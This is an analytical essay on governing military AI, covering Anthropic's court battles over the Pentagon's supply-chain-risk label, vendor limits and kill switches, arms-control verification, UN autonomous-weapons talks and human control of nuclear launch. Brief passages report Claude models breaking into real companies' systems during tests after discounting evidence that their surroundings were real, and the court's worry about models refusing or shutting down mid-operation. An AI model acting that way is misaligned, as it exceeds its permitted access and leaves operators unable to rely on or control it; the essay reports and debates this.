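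In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeals opinion at length, press reports in the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation, and it had no means of stopping Claude even if it had objected.

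### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the power under either law, in September 2025.

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

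| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
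| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the ban on dealing with contractors and most agencies' bans | Left the designation in force |

#### Is a refusal "manipulation"?

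Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. But the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

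Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

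Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read manipulation as something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Anthropic had been open about its restrictions from the start. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming an official threat to national security.

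Her reading is more persuasive because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and changes the models with each new version, so a secretary could seemingly declare any of these companies a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, similarly criticises the uncertainty this creates for contractors. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and presumably meant the change to matter.

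The 2018 law also requires a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, which would have been less intrusive. The majority accepted that a complete break was reasonable, because contractors also used the model and checking each of those uses would have been slow and uncertain. Lin, applying a similar requirement in the older law, found no evidence of which other measures the Pentagon had considered.

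#### Punishment for speech, or for a refusal?

The two courts disagree outright on free speech. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy, but they differed on whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly.

Lin did not think the two limits explained why the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. They had been in the contract for two years without complaint, and no one mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract, which implied that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

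The appeals court gave more weight to the ultimatum. Hegseth had said he would designate Anthropic if it refused the term, and when it refused, he did. That is good evidence that the refusal mattered. But the refusal explains the loss of the Pentagon's business much better than it explains an order to every contractor to cut all commercial ties with the company, or a ban at agencies that do no military work. Both motives may well have played a part.

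The government's lawyers later described a much milder restriction than the one Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, they told Lin's court that the designation under the older law did not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, or even from using it as a tool to write software that would go into a military system.

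### Since October

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former security officials, including former CIA head Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

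Legal commentators have mostly argued over what Congress meant. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) contends that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, but that Congress's statements suggest it had other threats in mind.

The court does not seem to have answered yet. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

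For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removed the other designation and most of the wider ban. The government had been working with Anthropic in the meantime. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the company's newer model, Mythos, according to press reports in the record of Lin's case.

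### The rule in NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 covers vendors in general and bars any outside party from acting without approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the government has fielded. It also includes an instruction on contracts with companies that restrict how agencies use their products.

The rule mainly affects remote access. It would forbid an American vendor from doing to the Pentagon what Microsoft did to the Israeli unit. It would have changed little about Claude, because Anthropic had no access to deployed copies and the Pentagon already approved each new version.

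The rule is harder to apply to trained refusals. If a model refuses a task because of training it received before delivery, nobody has modified a fielded system. The Pentagon would have to find such refusals in testing, or require the vendor to list them. A contractual limit doesn't disable anything either, which is presumably why the memorandum deals with contracts separately.

A ban on remote changes can also delay the response to a dangerous fault. Vendors sometimes discover such faults after delivery, and the system may stay in use for hours while they wait for approval to act. The vendor should warn the operators at once, and an officer who is always on call should decide whether to pause the system. The ban also needs technical enforcement, because a vendor that keeps a working password can still break it. Running the model on government servers, with keys that only the government holds,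 is much safer than relying on the vendor's promise.

### The government's best case

In a democracy, voters can choose and remove the people who decide on war, but not a company's chief executive. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product will support, it shares command of the armed forces without being accountable to the public for the result.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

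If vendors can limit military use of their AI, some might set limits that supporters of Anthropic's two would oppose. For example, a vendor whose owner does business with a hostile country might forbid the use of its software to defend that country's neighbour. Musk's decision about Sevastopol shows how much one person's view of a war can matter when an army depends on a private service. An armed force may also use dozens of vendors. If each has its own forbidden uses, officers would need legal advice to work out which tools they can use in an operation.

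This is a very strong argument against remote access and a fairly strong one against refusals that the military doesn't know about. It is much weaker against a contractual limit that both sides read before signing, because the government can reject the limit and buy from someone else, as Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. The argument does not require the government to damage the company's other business.

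### The vendor's best case

A manufacturer often knows better than the buyer where its product fails. Aircraft makers set a maximum speed for each aircraft, but this doesn't put them in command of the air force. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

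Independent evidence supports the limit on weapons. In nuclear crisis tests, several companies' models often answered the same question differently when researchers repeated it. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which would be a dangerous fault in a weapon. The vendor's knowledge matters more when the buyer tests less, and the Pentagon has shrunk its own test office.

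The Pentagon can answer that an aircraft's maximum speed is advice. A pilot may exceed it to escape a missile, and the manufacturer can't prevent it. On that view, Anthropic should have described the risk and left the decision to commanders. A model's reliability also changes, so a limit based on it should end when tests show the model is reliable enough.

The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because a model could be very good at monitoring Americans. Anthropic's objection is mainly political and moral, and engineers have no special authority on how much surveillance a country should allow. Its better argument is that people may decline to take part in what they think is wrong, provided they say so in advance and don't abandon a customer mid-operation. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

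In the United States, the Defense Production Act can require companies to put military orders first, but no court has ruled on whether it can force a company to drop its terms of use or retrain a model.

### Buyers abroad

The American case depends on American procurement law, and Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not take this form in Europe. Governments that import their AI also have to worry that the vendor's own government may order it to stop supplying them. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought through an American government programme, and the supplier, Maxar, had to comply.

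NSPM-11 gives such countries no protection. A foreign army that wants the same assurance as the Pentagon has to run models on its own computers and keep a second supplier. A model with publicly available files is attractive because no vendor can withdraw it.

### What check remains without vendors

Vendors were never a strong check on military AI, because a company can drop its own limits or lose the customer. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying the company's two limits, and a competitor announced a deal the day after Anthropic refused to drop them. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, but other companies continued the work. In 2025, Google also withdrew its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

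The public learned from the refusal what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, which a private clause could not have revealed. Senators introduced several bills on military AI in the following months, although other events, including the strike on the school in Minab, also pushed them to act. If vendors learn from the appeals ruling that a public refusal can cost them billions of dollars, they may keep the next disagreement secret.

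Without vendor limits, the meaning of "lawful" becomes much more important. The main domestic limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, unless Congress puts them into law. International law still applies, but courts rarely get the chance to enforce it against a government at war.

The Constitution and various statutes restrict surveillance of Americans, but people can seldom prove that they are being watched. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine secret programmes, but their independence has suffered. Soldiers and officials can still refuse an unlawful order, though automation means the government needs fewer people to cooperate.

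Under a better arrangement, the vendor would share what it knows about the model but have no remote access to it. Before a sale, the vendor would list the uses for which it thinks the model is unreliable, together with its test results and every kind of task it has trained the model to refuse. An official who wanted to use the model for something on the list would have to justify it in writing to the inspector general and the relevant committees, much as after a failed audit. The vendor could still decline to renew the contract if it gave the military enough notice, say six months, to replace the model safely.

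Under this arrangement, the Pentagon would keep command of its weapons, and someone outside the chain of command would receive any warning from the model's developers. The arrangement would work much better for weapons than for surveillance, where the dispute is over what the law should allow. Only legislators can settle that dispute, and a contract that permits "any lawful use" will then permit whatever uses they make lawful.

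## Controls between rival states

Legislators who limit their own forces' use of AI have to consider rivals who may accept no limits. Critics of controls on military AI often argue that a country that slows its systems with checks will lose to one that doesn't. Their argument depends on the assumptions that checks slow systems a lot, that speed decides wars, and that faulty systems do little damage to the side that uses them.

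A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Two rival states each decide whether to keep human checks on their weapons. If one drops them while the other keeps them, the first gains 4 and the second loses 4. A state that drops the checks also loses 1 through accidents, whatever its rival does. The table shows the results for one state.

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
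|---|---|---|
| State keeps checks | 0 | −4 |
| State drops checks | +3 | −1 |

The state does better in both columns if it drops its checks. Its rival reasons the same way, so both drop their checks and get −1 instead of the 0 they would get by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual argument for a treaty.

If the harm from accidents is 6 instead of 1, the bottom row becomes −2 and −6, and the state should keep its checks even if its rival drops its own. The objection therefore depends on whether the military advantage is bigger than the harm from accidents.

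### How much speed the checks cost

Many controls take no time during a battle. Testing, audits and limits on where a weapon can operate all come before the fighting, and software can keep records without delaying anyone. Human approval takes time, but often much less than the software saves. If AI cuts the time needed to find a target and plan a strike from ten hours to ten minutes, adding a ten-minute review brings the total to 20 minutes, which still saves 9 hours and 40 minutes.

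That does not help if the target is a rocket launcher that fires and drives away within 15 minutes. The review would make the force miss a launcher it would otherwise have hit. Defence against incoming missiles leaves even less time.

Checks can also delay new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jammers within weeks, so a drone would no longer work by the time it passed a six-month review. This supports using automatic tests for small updates, but it doesn't justify skipping tests on a system that will be in service for years.

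### Whether speed decides wars

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and the war was over in six days. The speed of the attack was central to the victory, but it did not require anyone to decide quickly. Israeli planners had spent years preparing, so they had plenty of time to check the targets.

Speed matters most in a duel, such as a missile against a ship's gun, and in a short war over an island or a strip of border, which may end before the slower side can recover. It matters less in a long war, where industry, allies and the willingness to keep fighting matter more. The rapid strikes on Iran in 2026, for example, were inconclusive.

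### Faulty weapons and their owners

The US Navy entered the Second World War having barely tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, partly because each torpedo was expensive. The torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or hit ships without exploding. The navy took until late 1943 to fix all three faults, and until then submarine crews risked their lives firing unreliable torpedoes. In October 1944 a newer model circled back and sank the submarine that had fired it, the USS *Tang*, killing 78 of its crew.

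AI adds faults that an enemy can exploit. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to reach a robot trained to detect people. All eight reached it undetected, two of them by hiding under a cardboard box. If an army fielded the robot without such a test, its enemy could find the fault first.

So the third premise is the weakest, though a government that is about to lose a war may still prefer an unreliable weapon to none. Self-interest also protects some people much better than others. A general has strong reason to prevent a drone from attacking friendly troops, but much less reason to prevent it from attacking foreign civilians, whose deaths don't weaken the army. Rivals will probably keep some checks without any agreement, but the checks that protect the other side's civilians need a treaty, and rivals may cheat on a treaty.

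### Why nobody can see the human

New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, worked because missiles are large enough to monitor. Satellites could count silos, and inspectors could visit bases to check how many warheads a missile carried.

Inspectors cannot verify human control by counting weapons. A drone that waits for an officer's approval has the same wings, camera and warhead as one that doesn't, and the difference may be a single setting. Inspectors could read the software, but the owner could replace it the next day. A live demonstration in which an officer presses "approve" would show only what happens while inspectors are watching.

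States also have good reason to refuse such inspections, since a rival who reads a weapon's software can look for ways to fool it. At UN talks in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

A weapon's behaviour can show that no person approved its targets. If fifty drones all pick new targets within a second of a change on the ground, no person approved each choice. A slow attack doesn't prove that someone did, because it may also have happened without human involvement.

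Even after an attack, investigators can struggle to establish whether a weapon chose its own target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether any drone had chosen its own target, and nobody has publicly settled the question since. The manufacturer said that an operator always makes the decision.

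### Partial answers

**Sealed records.** *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a way for states to keep attack records secret unless a strike is disputed. Each state would record every attack, including who approved it and what they saw, and give an international body only a short code computed from the record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but it would no longer match if the record were changed. If someone later disputes a strike, the state discloses that one record and the body checks it against the code. A state could still write a false record or never submit a code for an attack.

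**Inspection after incidents.** Investigating one suspicious strike requires far less access than monitoring a whole arsenal. But the state under suspicion usually controls the evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders, and Moscow hid them until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but members have been so reluctant to use this power that it has become largely theoretical.

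States could agree on limits that outsiders can observe, such as the number of armed drones near a border, their range, the size of their warheads, or zones that no uncrewed craft may enter. Rivals could check much of this with satellites and radar. The limits would reduce the damage that a fault or a lie could do, though they would not put a person in charge of the weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Scharre, suggested a code of conduct for autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet warships to keep out of each other's way. It also suggested that states mark autonomous craft so that others can recognise them.

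The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A call can't stop an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but it can prevent a second one if both sides can pause their weapons. A hotline also fails if the other side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

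States have sometimes kept arms agreements that nobody could verify. A 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently has no inspectors, yet armies have largely observed it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union violated it by running an enormous secret weapons programme. Blinding lasers had modest military use, whereas Soviet leaders thought germ weapons might matter a great deal. Autonomous weapons look more like germ weapons in this respect, since many armies expect to depend on them.

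### The UN talks

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, the treaty that also contains the 1996 rules on mines. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

The CCW's expert group was under some pressure to finish in 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution from its 2025 session, called on the group to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated a 2023 appeal for prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by the end of the year. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world is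 close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

#### September: the experts' report

The expert group's last session ended on 4 September. That day Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement. The group did adopt a report by consensus in the end, after closed-door talks that removed a good deal of it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation and a Human Rights Watch statement, gives these changes:

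- American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.
- They cut a rule that people must review military targets identified by AI before an attack.
- The final text dropped explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who is responsible.
- It also dropped references to the design and development of weapons.

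The second cut matters most for human authority because the rule it removed came closest to requiring a person in the loop. The report still says that compliance with international law requires human judgment and control. Turkey stated that it did not read this as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and the United States could easily share that reading.

The group also made some progress on a definition, which had divided states for years. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets would count even if its owner promised to use it only with human approval. Inspectors have a better chance of finding out what a system can do than how its crew has used it, though a software update can add the capability after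 they leave.

#### November: "negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, held every five years or so, met in Geneva from 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of its committees, had circulated a plan for thirty days of negotiation over two years and a draft treaty by 2028. Løvold (2026) noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had just voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI weapons.

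The conference went badly from the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed by the end of the final night. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but by Friday night the proposal was for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

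States then gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

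The critics' argument is stronger, since Russia or the United States can block a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The two years may still produce a detailed draft, which would let willing states complete a treaty elsewhere.

#### Who wants what

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty and is rewriting its own rules on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had not released its new directive by late September, so American diplomats were negotiating while their government's policy was unsettled.

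**Russia** argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It accepts the expert group as a forum, which suits it because it has a veto there. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate welcomed the group's "meaningful work" at the General Assembly's 2025 session.

**China** says it supports a ban, but the ban would cover very few weapons. Its 2018 position paper includes only weapons that have several features at once, among them that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch would exempt it. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which leaves it free to build most of what it is developing.

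Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. However, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) points out that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are the reluctant ones.

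Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines did this after the CCW's 1996 protocol stopped short of a ban, and secured the Ottawa treaty within about eighteen months. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made mines much less acceptable and the trade in them shrank. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw because Russia was threatening them and had never given up its own mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would face the same strain whenever a member felt in danger.

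### The summits

Governments have also tried an easier route through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits produce non-binding declarations, so a state gives up very little by signing.

Support from the largest powers has fallen. At the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

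At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined. The signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

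Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem at the summit as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves. Ukraine is a counterexample. It signed the principles while using some of the most advanced drones in the world against a larger enemy, and evidently did not think that signing would make it lose the war. However, the principles were loose enough to restrict it very little.

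### Nuclear launch

Rivals agree most about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The harm from an accident would far outweigh any advantage of letting a machine decide, so a state has reason to keep a person in charge whatever its rival does. Verification is also less important, because a state that cheated would mostly endanger itself.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Russia, which inherited the semi-automatic Perimeter system, did not join the Lima statement, and its public position gives rivals little assurance.

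American legislators have tried to write human control over nuclear launches into law. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass, but Congress put a weaker statement into the defense act for fiscal 2025. The Senate's 2026 draft of the act contains an outright prohibition.

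| Text | What it protects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French pledge, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use them | None |
| Defense act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | A statement of policy |
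| Senate draft, 2026 | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate | Binding on the US government if enacted |

The Senate's rule would be the hardest for a later administration to drop, but it is narrower than the 2022 pledge, which at least mentions the information that reaches a leader.

#### Before the decision

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports with 97 percent confidence that missiles are incoming. An officer passes the report on, and a second program proposes three responses and recommends one. The president has about ten minutes and no other source of information, and picks the recommended option. This would satisfy the Lima statement and very probably the Senate's rule because a human made the decision, even though software supplied nearly everything the president knew.

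The 2022 pledge covers "informing" a decision, but it might also be met because an officer handled the report, even though that officer had no raw sensor data to check it against.

Armed forces want to use AI in nuclear command and missile warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions itself. Chinese researchers are working on similar software for missile warning. Neither country is breaking any promise it has made by doing this. A stricter agreement might require people to see each sensor's readings separately, but neither side could verify the other's compliance without access to its most secret computers.

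AI that isn't part of any nuclear system can also make nuclear war more likely. A country that can't protect its silos relies on missiles carried by trucks or submarines to survive a first strike. Software that searches satellite images and sonar data for those missiles is ordinary military intelligence, and none of the four texts restricts it. If a government believes a rival can find most of its missiles, it has a reason to launch them sooner and on less evidence of an attack, even if a human makes the decision.
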